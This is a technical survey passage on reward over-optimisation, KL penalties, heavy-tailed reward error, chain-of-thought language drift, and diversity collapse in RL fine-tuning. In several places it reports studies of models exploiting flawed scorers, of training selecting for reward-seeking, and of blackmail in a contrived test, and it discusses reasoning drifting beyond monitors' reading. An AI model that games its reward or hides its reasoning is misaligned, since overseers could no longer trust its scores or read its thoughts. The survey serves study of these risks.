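Measuring over-optimisation with human raters takes a great many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised GPT-3-type policies against the proxies, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked the gold model's scores.

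Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and set the initial gold score to zero. The curves that fitted best were

- best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants that differ between the two methods and between proxies. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and takes e times the distance, or about 7.4 times the divergence, to return to zero. It cannot be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

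Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats of KL divergence), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, as KL divergence grew, the gold score rose and then fell more slowly under reinforcement learning than under rejection sampling. This doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because a policy can drift from its starting point in ways that affect neither the gold score nor the proxy score. Ziegler and colleagues found that PPO runs of ordinary length end well below the reward–KL frontier. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how much two methods have optimised. When they plotted gold score against proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

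Gao and colleagues found less support for explicit KL penalties. Across PPO runs with different penalty strengths, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its start. The penalty made runs settle earlier, much as early stopping would have done. This fits the theory for natural gradients, where a penalty changes how fast the policy moves along its path but not the path itself. The proxy scores fit the theory less well, because penalised runs had higher proxy scores at the same divergence, with no matching gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their settings, and PPO also limits how far each update moves the policy, even without a KL penalty.

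According to Gao and colleagues, the gold score falls instead of levelling off mainly because of outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may always be better within the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus such noise, a fixed fraction of every gain in proxy score would be real (half, if the two parts had equal variances), so the gold score would never fall.

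Larger proxy reward models did better, as did those trained on more data, but fewer than about 2,000 comparisons gave almost no benefit. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same divergence, so the larger policy was not more prone to over-optimisation.

### What later measurements add

Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too. When GPT-4 judged quality, the reinforcement-learning curve above fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Correcting the objective for response length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so such training exploits other features besides length.

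Gao and colleagues could not find a simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget in nats. The smaller of log M and K therefore limits the gain. This result assumes that the true rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution.

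1. A policy within K nats of the base policy can gain at most σ√(2K). For any t > 0, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2, and the best choice of t gives this bound.
2. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and nothing is known about the rest. The best of N normal draws is only about σ√(2 log N) above the average, so the gain from the data grows with the square root of the logarithm of M.

The smaller limit applies, which suggests a KL budget of about log M. Increasing M from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises log M from 9.2 to 13.8 nats but increases the predicted gain by only 22%.

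The test of the rule used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the ground truth and proxy reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule explained 97% to 99% of the variance, both for best-of-n and for sampling from an exponentially tilted policy. The theory is less secure than this fit suggests. It assumes that one response's reward carries no information about another's, whereas a reward model is useful because it generalises. The formula also levels off at large K, so a developer can use it to estimate where extra divergence stops helping, but not how much harm further divergence does.

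### Heavy-tailed errors

The exploit in the example gains only 0.2 over a real success. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers errors with no upper limit. It writes the score as U = V + X, where V is the true utility and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding a level t shrinks more slowly than any exponential in t. The main theorem shows that if a reference model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, a policy can have a mean score as high as you like while its KL divergence from the reference model is as close to zero as you like.

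The proof constructs the policy:

1. Choose a high threshold t. Let P(t) be the reference probability of a score above t.
2. Scale up all outputs above the threshold by the same factor, until their total probability is c/t. Since each scores more than t, the mean rises by about c or more.
3. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) ln(c/(t P(t))). With a heavy tail, −ln P(t) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

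Suppose the reference model's score exceeds t with probability P(t) = 1/t³, and a new policy raises that probability to 1/t while keeping the relative probabilities of outputs on each side of t the same. At t = 1,000, the mean score rises by about 1.5 at a KL divergence of 0.013 nats from the reference model. At t = 1,000,000, it rises by the same amount at 0.00003 nats. With an exponential tail, P(t) = exp(−t), the same change raises the mean by about 1 at a divergence of about one nat for any large t.

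If V is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference model has almost the same utility as the reference model, so nearly all of its very high score is error. The Boltzmann target doesn't exist in this case, because Z is infinite at every β.

Filtering outputs with a high reward threshold does not protect against sufficiently heavy-tailed reward error. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is independent of the utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the mean utility of outputs scoring above a threshold t returns to the reference mean as t grows. If the error is independent and light-tailed and utility is unbounded, mean utility under KL-regularised training grows without limit as the KL coefficient β shrinks. Filtering gives the same result as t grows, under a slightly stronger condition on the error's tail.

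The scores from a real reward model can't strictly be heavy-tailed, because a finite context window allows only finitely many inputs, but they could still behave that way over the range that matters. Kwa and colleagues used Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, to score 16,000 texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat, and found that the scores were approximately normally distributed. For random token sequences, the distribution looked normal with a smaller reward model and was ambiguous with Starling. They also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. A policy that returned the best one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in mean reward, so this exploit is useless under a KL penalty, though a stronger search might find a better one.

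Light tails do not explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors were not independent of utility. They give an example in which errors average zero at every level of utility. Utility is normally distributed, and the score is noisy only for outputs with utility between −1 and 1. Very high scores then come almost entirely from outputs in that range with large positive errors, and the mean utility of high-scoring outputs approaches zero as the score increases.

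The theorem also shows only that some bad policies score very well on the objective. Kwa and colleagues think training would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence, which could still raise utility. Their result is a reason to bound the reward, but it isn't evidence that current training fails in this way. Bounding the reward can also distort the goal if true rewards are heavy-tailed, as a trading system's profits are.

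### What a KL bound guarantees about rare bad behaviour

Developers sometimes treat a small KL divergence as evidence that a model has not acquired dangerous habits. For a behaviour with probability p under the reference model and q under the policy, the divergence is at least

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

because any shifts among outputs with or without the behaviour only add to it. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which analyses training with noisy verifiers, uses the same split between the total probability of bad outputs and the changes within each group.

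A KL budget therefore limits q only weakly. With a budget of one nat, a behaviour that starts at one in a million can reach 9.5%, and one that starts at one in a trillion can reach 4.3%. Only a probability of exactly zero cannot increase. Removing a useful behaviour that appears in 1% of responses, such as a safety warning, also adds only 0.01 nats. Reported divergences are averages over prompts, so an average of 0.1 nats could mean 10 nats on one prompt in a hundred.

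Some methods limit how much any output's probability can increase, which is much more useful here than a limit on KL divergence. A filter multiplies an output's probability by at most 1/s₀, where s₀ is the pass rate, and best-of-n multiplies it by at most n. At a pass rate of 30%, the filter can raise a one-in-a-million behaviour to at most 3.3 in a million. The filter's KL divergence is 1.204 nats, and another policy with the same divergence could produce the behaviour 11% of the time.

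How much the Boltzmann target can raise an output's probability depends on the rewards. Suppose one output in a million in the exploit example exploited a flaw that gave it a reward of 2.5 instead of 1.2. At β = 0.1, this output would have 87% of the target's probability. Best-of-eight would return it at most eight times in a million.

These limits apply when a developer filters or selects outputs at sampling time. Fine-tuning on the selected outputs weakens them, because the network generalises from its training data. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that removing examples of bad behaviour from fine-tuning data often works surprisingly poorly. They studied traits of a Gemini model, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test scenario. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses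 removed both traits, while dropping the prompts did not. The model seems to learn the traits from responses that look harmless. Fine-tuning on outputs from a filter that rejects every visible exploit may therefore still produce a model that exploits the scorer.

### Language drift under verifiable rewards

A verifier that checks only the final answer puts no direct pressure on the reasoning that a model writes beforehand, its chain of thought. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study whether that text stays readable. They define language drift as the forward divergence KL(human language‖policy), taken over reasoning and answer together, and prove three theorems:

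- Training on verifiable rewards permits unlimited drift while the expected reward keeps rising.
- Supervised fine-tuning has a finite limit, because the policy must keep fitting a fixed dataset.
- For any limit on drift, some policy beyond the limit earns a higher expected reward.

Sullivan and Koller base their most worrying conclusion, that developers cannot keep reasoning readable without losing performance, on the third theorem, which is weaker than it sounds. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a policy does so more often but writes exactly the reasoning a person would write for each answer. Its drift, measured by forward KL, is 0.37 nats at 99.9% accuracy, 1.06 nats at 99.9999%, and infinite at 100%, even though its reasoning is all in ordinary English. The drift grows because forward KL heavily penalises the policy for no longer making human mistakes. Sullivan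 and Koller accept that the drift can come entirely from the answers. They reply that on problems people can't solve, if a model gave correct answers after human-like wrong reasoning, its words would have to have changed meaning. That is a fair point about such problems, but a model could also find correct reasoning and write it in plain language.

The first theorem describes training without a KL penalty. With a penalty and rewards between 0 and 1, the Boltzmann target's drift exceeds the reference model's by at most 1/β nats, but this bound is 1,000 nats when β = 0.001.

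Their experiments trained three small base models on GSM8K using either supervised fine-tuning or DAPO, a reinforcement learning method, with five random seeds per method. To measure readability, they cut each reasoning text short and asked three other models to guess its final answer without seeing the question. They also had models from the other seeds guess. The last two columns give the difference in readability between reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning at similar accuracy, with negative values meaning that reinforcement learning was less readable.

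| | Accuracy, reinforcement learning | Accuracy, supervised | Readability to other models | Readability to other seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12% | 24% | −0.18 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | +0.01 | +0.39 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems, and much of its improvement came from learning to stop after answering. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour. Llama's and Gemma's outputs also became harder for other training runs of the same model to read, so each run seems to have drifted in its own direction. This is a problem for using one model to monitor another.

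The pattern fits their hypothesis, but it comes from only three models, and Qwen differs from the other two in more ways than the novelty of the task. Llama and Gemma were also wrong most of the time, so some of their unreadable text may be poor reasoning instead of a new dialect. The experiments do not test the claim that readability reduces performance.

Evidence is mixed on whether rewarding language consistency reduces accuracy. DeepSeek found that rewarding R1 for staying in one language made its reasoning more readable but slightly less accurate. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) cites an experiment with a small model in which rewarding accuracy alone reduced language consistency to zero, and adding a reward for consistency restored it with no loss of accuracy. The paper's own method for training a model to reason in Greek uses no KL penalty and rewards the right language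 directly. It is much easier to check which language a text is in than whether its words mean what they appear to mean.

### Which traits training makes more common

Language drift and exploits are both traits that spread during training. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The aim is to identify which pressure favours a misaligned trait so that developers can remove the cause. Apollo Research argues that debate about these pressures relies mostly on qualitative arguments, and that measurements would give both sides something to test. The team reports checking the framework on several reinforcement-learning pipelines.

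In natural-gradient training without a KL penalty, the average level of any trait changes at a rate equal to the covariance between the trait and the reward. A trait can therefore become more common without causing the reward. Suppose a verbal habit appears in 40% of high-scoring outputs and 20% of failures, or 26% of outputs overall. Keeping only the high-scoring outputs raises its frequency to 40%, even if the habit contributes nothing to success.

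*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this idea with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. The equation splits a change in a trait's average into selection, where outputs with the trait become more common, and transmission, where the trait changes within otherwise similar outputs. The experiment trained a model with GRPO on GSM8K and measured traits as features of its activations at layer 12. Training could change only the layers after that, so the same text always had the same trait scores, and any change in a trait's average had to come from selection.

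A feature's correlation with the reward at the start of training was associated with the direction in which the feature later moved, but did not determine how far it moved. The correlation can also change during training, and accuracy kept improving after the features had levelled off. An early measurement may therefore help a developer identify which traits are likely to spread, but it is a poor predictor of how common they will become.

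Training can select for an initially rare trait if that trait raises reward across enough tasks. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training selects for reward-seeking, meaning reasoning about what will score well, over habits that score well without it. In the model, training on more diverse tasks can offset a lower starting probability of reward-seeking, and the boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. This is plausibly because a habit suited to one task helps only on that task, while reasoning about the scorer helps on all of them. This is a hypothesis from a toy model, but it identifies a risk that a KL penalty on each task separately would not reveal.

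### Reading KL-penalised training as conditioning

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, give a more hopeful account of the KL penalty. They treat a pretrained language model as a predictor of the text the world produces. A prompt conditions the model on some text having appeared, and the model predicts the rest. They argue that fine-tuning with a KL penalty can also extract such conditional predictions. If so, the result is a model that produces a selected part of what it already predicted, such as the work of a careful researcher, rather than a system built to maximise a score. They consider this the safest known way to get work somewhat better than a human's from such models.

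Their argument builds on the Bayesian reading of Korbak and colleagues, and for the filtered model it is exact.

Hubinger and colleagues stress that a developer can condition only on observations, not on facts. If a developer asks a predictor for a future in which a camera shows a diamond in its vault, the possible futures include ones in which a thief has put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. In the exploit example, the developer wants outputs that succeed but can condition only on whether they pass, and 10% of the passing outputs are exploits.

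With a graded reward and β = 0.1, the imaginary judge in the Bayesian reading accepts every exploit but only 13.5% of real successes. The Boltzmann target is still a valid conditional distribution, but it conditions on acceptance by a judge nobody would choose.

Almost any policy is a conditional distribution for some judge. Given a policy q and a reference model p that can both produce the same outputs, setting the reward to β log(q/p) makes q the Boltzmann target. A collapsed policy is the limiting case, where the judge accepts only one answer. Describing training as conditioning is therefore reassuring only when the developer would endorse the condition and a fair share of the reference model's outputs meet it. If only one output in a billion does, the result depends on the part of the model's predictions that developers have tested least. Hubinger and colleagues see a particular danger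 in such rare conditions, because a predictor conditioned on text that people rarely produce may assign a high probability to another AI system having written it. They also doubt whether prediction is the best description of a model trained on human feedback.

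## Checking the spread of a trained model's outputs

Developers normally finish a training run with a mean reward and perhaps a KL divergence, but these don't measure how many kinds of good answer the model can still give. A developer can estimate how many it should give by sampling the reference model, which requires no training, and then compare the trained model with that estimate.

### Estimating the target from reference samples

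Ziegler and colleagues estimated the reward–KL frontier by reweighting samples from the original model. The same calculation works as a check on a finished run:

1. For each test prompt, draw outputs from the reference model at temperature 1, without cutting off unlikely tokens, and score them with the training reward.
2. Weight each output by exp(reward/β) and divide the weights by their sum. Weighted averages then estimate any property of the Boltzmann target, such as its pass rate or the share of each type of solution.
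3. Draw outputs from the trained policy at the same settings and compute the same properties.

With a binary reward, Dymetman's formulas use the reference pass rate s₀ to calculate the target's pass rate and KL divergence. The reference samples that pass are draws from the filtered model, so they also show how the target divides its probability among correct answers.

Reweighting makes a sample less informative. In the four-output example with graded rewards, 1,000 reference samples are about as informative as 825 samples from the target at β = 0.5 and about 158 at β = 0.1. With a binary reward and a small β, the equivalent number of target samples is about the number of reference samples that pass. If the reference model passes a prompt once in a thousand attempts, 1,000 samples will contain about one correct answer, so we can learn almost nothing from them about how varied the correct answers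 should be.

The identity behind the Boltzmann target also gives the policy's distance from it:

KL(policy‖target) = log Z − (mean reward)/β + KL(policy‖reference)

Z is the average of exp(reward/β) over the reference samples, and the other two terms come from the policy's own samples. For example, the policy that ordinary gradient ascent reached at a pass rate of 0.760 has the same pass rate as the binary-reward target at β = 0.5. Its distance from that target is 1.07 − 1.52 + 0.50, or about 0.05 nats. The distance is this small even though the policy gives C nearly two-thirds less probability than the target does.

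The forward divergence, KL(filtered model‖policy), detects such losses better. It is the average of log(reference probability/policy probability) over the passing reference samples, minus log s₀. For the same policy it is 0.346 nats. Failures contribute 0.274 of this, which is −ln(pass rate), and the uneven split between B and C contributes the remaining 0.072. This remainder would be infinite if the policy stopped producing C.

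The forward divergence, KL(target‖policy), is also more useful when β is tiny. At β = 0.001, each percentage point of failures adds 10 nats to KL(policy‖target), which outweighs everything else that contributes to it.

### What each measure misses

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) mainly measures variety by the probability that two correct outputs are different solutions. This pairwise diversity is 1 − Σqᵢ², where qᵢ is the share of correct outputs that use solution i. The table compares it with the more common measures for five policies from the running example, counting B and C as different solutions.

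| | Pass rate | Entropy (nats) | KL from reference (nats) | pass@4 | Distinct solutions in 4 draws | Pairwise diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 1.165 | 0 | 0.760 | 0.87 | 0.278 |
| Boltzmann target, binary reward, β = 0.5 | 0.760 | 1.037 | 0.450 | 0.997 | 1.40 | 0.278 |
| Ordinary gradient on the scores | 0.760 | 0.882 | 0.495 | 0.997 | 1.16 | 0.111 |
| Filtered model | 1 | 0.451 | 1.204 | 1 | 1.52 | 0.278 |
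| Always B | 1 | 0 | 1.386 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The filtered model has the same pass rate and pass@4 as a policy that always produces B, because both measures depend only on whether samples pass, regardless of which solution they contain.

Entropy includes variety among failed outputs, so it falls from 1.165 to 0.451 nats even when filtering works perfectly. Low entropy is worrying only if it is well below the target distribution's. In real text, entropy also counts differences in wording, and it can be high because the model produces garbled text.

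KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved but doesn't show which outputs lost probability. The gradient-trained policy is only 0.045 nats further from the reference model than the target is. With long responses, a harmless change of style could easily add more than that.

The number of distinct correct solutions in a sample depends on accuracy as well as variety. Four draws from the gradient-trained policy contain 1.16 distinct correct solutions on average, compared with 0.87 for the reference model. The policy's correct answers are much less varied than the reference model's, but it finds more distinct solutions because it fails less often.

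Pairwise diversity avoids this problem, but it requires at least two correct outputs per prompt. If there are n correct outputs and nᵢ of them use solution i, the unbiased estimate is 1 − Σnᵢ(nᵢ − 1)/[n(n − 1)]. For example, eight outputs with one solution and two with another give 1 − 58/90, or 0.356. Training changes which prompts have at least two correct outputs, so a before-and-after comparison may cover different prompts. Rare solutions also barely affect the measure. A model that uses one solution 99% of the time scores about 0.02 whether the other 1% of its outputs use one alternative or a hundred.

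Both measures depend on what counts as a different solution. A program can compare the colours in two solutions to a graph-colouring problem, but somebody has to decide whether two proofs or essays use the same idea.

### Estimating pass@k

On a prompt with pass rate s, pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. Putting the observed share of passes into this formula gives an answer that is too low on average. If c of n outputs pass, an unbiased estimate is

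pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all groups of k outputs that contain no pass. With one pass among four outputs, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.50, while the simpler calculation gives 0.44.

The estimate is noisiest when k equals n, because each prompt then counts as 1 if any sample passed and 0 otherwise. A prompt with a pass rate of 0.27% has an even chance of being solved in 256 attempts. Sampling both models again could reverse the result on many such prompts.

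Averages over a benchmark can also hide what happened to individual prompts. Suppose a model passes each of two prompts 30% of the time, and training changes the rates to 95% and 0%:

| | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.510 | 0.997 |
| After training | 0.475 | 0.499 | 0.500 |

Training has raised single-attempt accuracy by more than half, but the model can no longer solve one of the prompts, and the original model does better when both get just two attempts per prompt.

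A plot of pass rates by prompt can help check the spread of a trained model's outputs. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) sorts prompts by how often the base model solves them. For prompts in the "boundary" group, the base model has a pass rate below 10% but a more than 40% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, which means a pass rate above about 0.2%. Zhou uses separate samples for sorting and evaluation, because reusing the same samples would admit some prompts that the base model solved by luck and inflate its score on the group.

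### Why a run ends up narrow

A model's outputs may score low on diversity because the target distribution is narrow, because the network can't represent the target, or because optimisation stopped at a different distribution. These causes need different fixes, and the score doesn't distinguish them.

If the target distribution is narrow, the reweighted reference samples will show it, whether the narrowness comes from graded rewards with a small β or from the reference model itself. In that case, narrow outputs from the trained model are the result the objective specifies.

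With a binary reward and any positive β, the Boltzmann target has a higher pass rate than the reference model on every prompt the reference sometimes passes and sometimes fails, so its pass@k is higher for every k. If the trained model's pass@k is reliably below the reference model's on the prompts used for training, the trained model has not reached the target. Zhou makes the same argument and attributes the shortfall to finite sampling, because small groups of samples seldom contain a success on a hard prompt, while updates for easier prompts change the shared network and can make the rare correct answer even rarer.

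The network's limits are harder to test. Dymetman cites proofs that, for some simple verifiers, no ordinary next-token model can match the filtered model. To match it, the model would have to compute, at every token, how likely each continuation is to pass the verifier.

To test whether a policy is narrow because of the objective or because of poor optimisation, a developer can look for a broader policy in the same network, for instance by fitting the network to reference samples that pass, or by training with a larger β and then lowering it. The developer then compares J, the mean reward minus the KL penalty, for the two policies. If the broader policy has a higher J, the original optimisation failed to find it. If it has a lower J, the narrowness comes from the objective, and a better optimiser would not help. Failing to find a broader policy proves little, because the search may have been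 poor.

### The bigram experiment

Dymetman tests these ideas on a problem small enough to compute exactly. Each output is a string of three tokens, and each token is 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible outputs. An output passes if its first and last tokens match, and nine of the 27 pass. The reference model's probabilities for each token depend on all the earlier tokens. Dymetman set these probabilities at random, and the resulting model's outputs pass about 35% of the time.

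The trained policy is a bigram model, which samples each token based only on the one before it, so the last token depends on the first only through the middle one. The policy therefore cannot represent the filtered model, which spreads its probability over all nine passing outputs and has an entropy of about 2.0 nats.

Dymetman ran 8,000 steps of gradient ascent on the KL-regularised objective for each value of β. Every probability and gradient was exact, so there was no sampling noise. Entropy started near 3.1 nats and fell to 0.04.

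| 1/β | Entropy (nats) | Most common outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), with the rest widely spread |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

At 1/β = 5, three outputs hold 97% of the probability. The policy has learned to copy the previous token, which guarantees that the first and last tokens match. The other six passing outputs hold about 49% of the probability in the filtered model, but at most about 3% in the trained policy.

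A bigram policy that always passes can produce at most three outputs. If a middle token could follow two different first tokens, the policy would sometimes choose the wrong last token, so each middle token must go with a single first token. The policy drops at least six of the nine outputs because of the network's limits.

They do not explain the further collapse to one output. A copying policy can keep 000, 111 and 222 in their reference proportions and still pass every time. Its KL divergence from the reference model is about 1.7 nats, less than that of always producing 000, so it has a higher J at every β. The advantage in J is β times the difference in divergence, so it is very small at 1/β = 100. The bigram family contains a better policy than the one where gradient ascent stopped, so this part of the collapse is a failure of optimisation. Dymetman, however, presents the whole experiment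 as an example of a network's limits.

Other bigram policies were much closer to the filtered model. The one with the smallest forward divergence was 1.0 nats away, compared with 6.3 for the collapsed policy. The closest that Dymetman found by total variation was 0.37 away, compared with about 0.67 for the collapsed policy. But the policy with the smallest forward divergence passed only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference model, so it is better only for a developer who values coverage far more than accuracy.

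Total variation was misleading at moderate β. It first fell because probability was moving away from the failed outputs, then rose once the uneven split among passing outputs had the larger effect. The forward divergence rose throughout.

The experiment gave similar results with eight random reference models. At 1/β = 50, the average pass rate was 99.6% and the average entropy was 0.23 nats, with a standard deviation of 0.27. The variation in entropy suggests that some runs kept more than one output, as one would expect if the result depends partly on the path of training.

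Dymetman also trained a policy whose last token could depend on both earlier tokens. Such a policy can represent the filtered model, but gradient ascent from the reference model still collapsed when β was small. Strong early pressure to pass the filter drove the policy towards a single output before it got near the filtered model. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, which confirms that the path training took affected the outcome.

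### Whether training reduces what a model can solve

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence of narrowing in language models. It compares base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards, using mathematics, code and visual problems. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when both were allowed tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

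They also tracked one GRPO run, starting from the base model Qwen2.5-7B and training on 2,000 competition problems without a KL penalty. They tested the model on another 821 problems from the same source.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
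| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

By step 450, the model had lost a net total of about 43 test problems at 256 attempts per problem. Most of the loss came after step 150, while single-attempt test accuracy rose by only about 3 points. The early loss was small, and some algorithms didn't show one. PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ all scored slightly above the base model on the test problems at 256 attempts in Yue and colleagues' comparison of six algorithms.

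Lower entropy explains only part of the gap in pass@k between the trained model and the base model. When the trained model's sampling temperature was raised until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed lower. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much worse. The Boltzmann target doesn't explain this drop, so the drop probably came from the training process, though a single ablation can't show how.

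"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" concludes that reinforcement learning produces no new reasoning and that the base model limits what the trained model can achieve. The evidence for the loss of coverage is stronger than the evidence for this limit. On AIME 2024, the trained model solved 19 problems, all among the 23 that the base model solved. On a set of coding problems, however, it solved 20, including one that the base model had missed. The claim that the base model already contained the trained model's reasoning paths relies on the likelihood of 16 responses to each of two problems. The paper also leaves open whether a model trained for much longer would eventually overtake the base model.

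In several replies, researchers question what large-k scores measure. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that, when answers are numbers, enough attempts will hit the right one by chance. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniform random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the outputs are correct. In the two-prompt example, training lowers Cover@0.2 from 100% to 50% and raises Cover@0.5 from 0% to 50%. Cover@τ suits a user who sees one answer, but at most thresholds it doesn't count a solution that appears once in 200 attempts, which can still benefit a user with a reliable checker.

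*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as correct only if both the final answer and the reasoning are correct. It compares Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained with DAPO, using an 8-billion-parameter model to check each chain of reasoning several times. The trained model scored well even when its reasoning had to pass every check, and the comparison with the base model differed from the one based on answers alone. These findings depend on how well a fairly small model can judge difficult mathematics.

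Lucky guesses are unlikely to explain all of the crossover. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8K. They found at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. They also saw the crossover in code, where a guess would have to pass every test.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes the claim that training adds nothing. It tracked which problems a model could solve in 256 attempts and found that some unsolved problems became solvable during training, while the model stopped solving a growing number of others. The newly solved problems are weak evidence, because a fresh sample from the base model would also solve some of them by luck. A second experiment is more convincing. Training only on problems where all eight sampled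 responses had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on two benchmarks. Training on easier problems could lower pass@256, and the drop tended to be larger the easier the problems were.

Training on verifiable rewards doesn't always reduce the number of problems a model can solve in many attempts, and the effect varies greatly between models. In *ReCo*, Park, Hwang and colleagues (2026) trained three models with GRPO on the same mathematics problems. Average pass@64 over five benchmarks rose from 63.5% to 65.8% for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and from 68.4% to 69.0% for the 7-billion-parameter version, but fell from 59.7% to 46.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

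### The same reward with a different optimiser

*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) kept the verifier reward but replaced GRPO's gradients with an evolution strategy, a form of random search. The strategy makes many copies of the model, adds random noise to each copy's weights, and scores the copies. It then moves the original weights in the direction of the noise that scored best.

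One study compared GRPO with an evolution strategy by training three models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, using about the same computation for each method. GRPO's accuracy ended below the base model's at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. The evolution strategy raised average accuracy at 1, 16 and 32 attempts, though GRPO had the larger gain on a single attempt. The pattern in the averages was similar for a fourth model, trained on harder problems. In one model whose entropy was tracked, entropy stayed largely stable under the evolution strategy but fell sharply under GRPO.

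The theoretical explanation starts with the differences among the noisy copies. If one copy solves a problem 60% of the time and another never does, taking one attempt from each gives a 60% chance of solving it. Two attempts from a single model with the same average pass rate, 30%, give a 51% chance. But the final result is one model, not the set of copies, and the proof that it keeps this advantage needs further assumptions.

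Since the reward was the same, the experiment supports the view that narrowing depends on the optimiser. But the evolution strategy may simply have learned less and so lost less coverage. In Yue and colleagues' run, coverage also fell little at first. Comparing the optimisers at equal single-attempt accuracy would help to settle this.

### Problems with several correct answers

Most mathematics benchmarks can't show whether a model has stopped using one of its methods, because every correct derivation gives the same answer. d'Aliberti and colleagues built the ModeBench benchmark to measure this. Its problems have several solutions, and a program checks each output and identifies which solution it is. The five types of task are colouring graphs, reaching a number by arithmetic, writing small Python functions, choosing steps in algebra and planning snacks from a pantry.

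Training Qwen2.5-3B on each task with three reinforcement-learning methods reduced pairwise diversity in 14 of the 15 combinations of task and method. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the number was as low as 22. The total number of distinct solutions in eight attempts sometimes rose anyway, because accuracy had improved.

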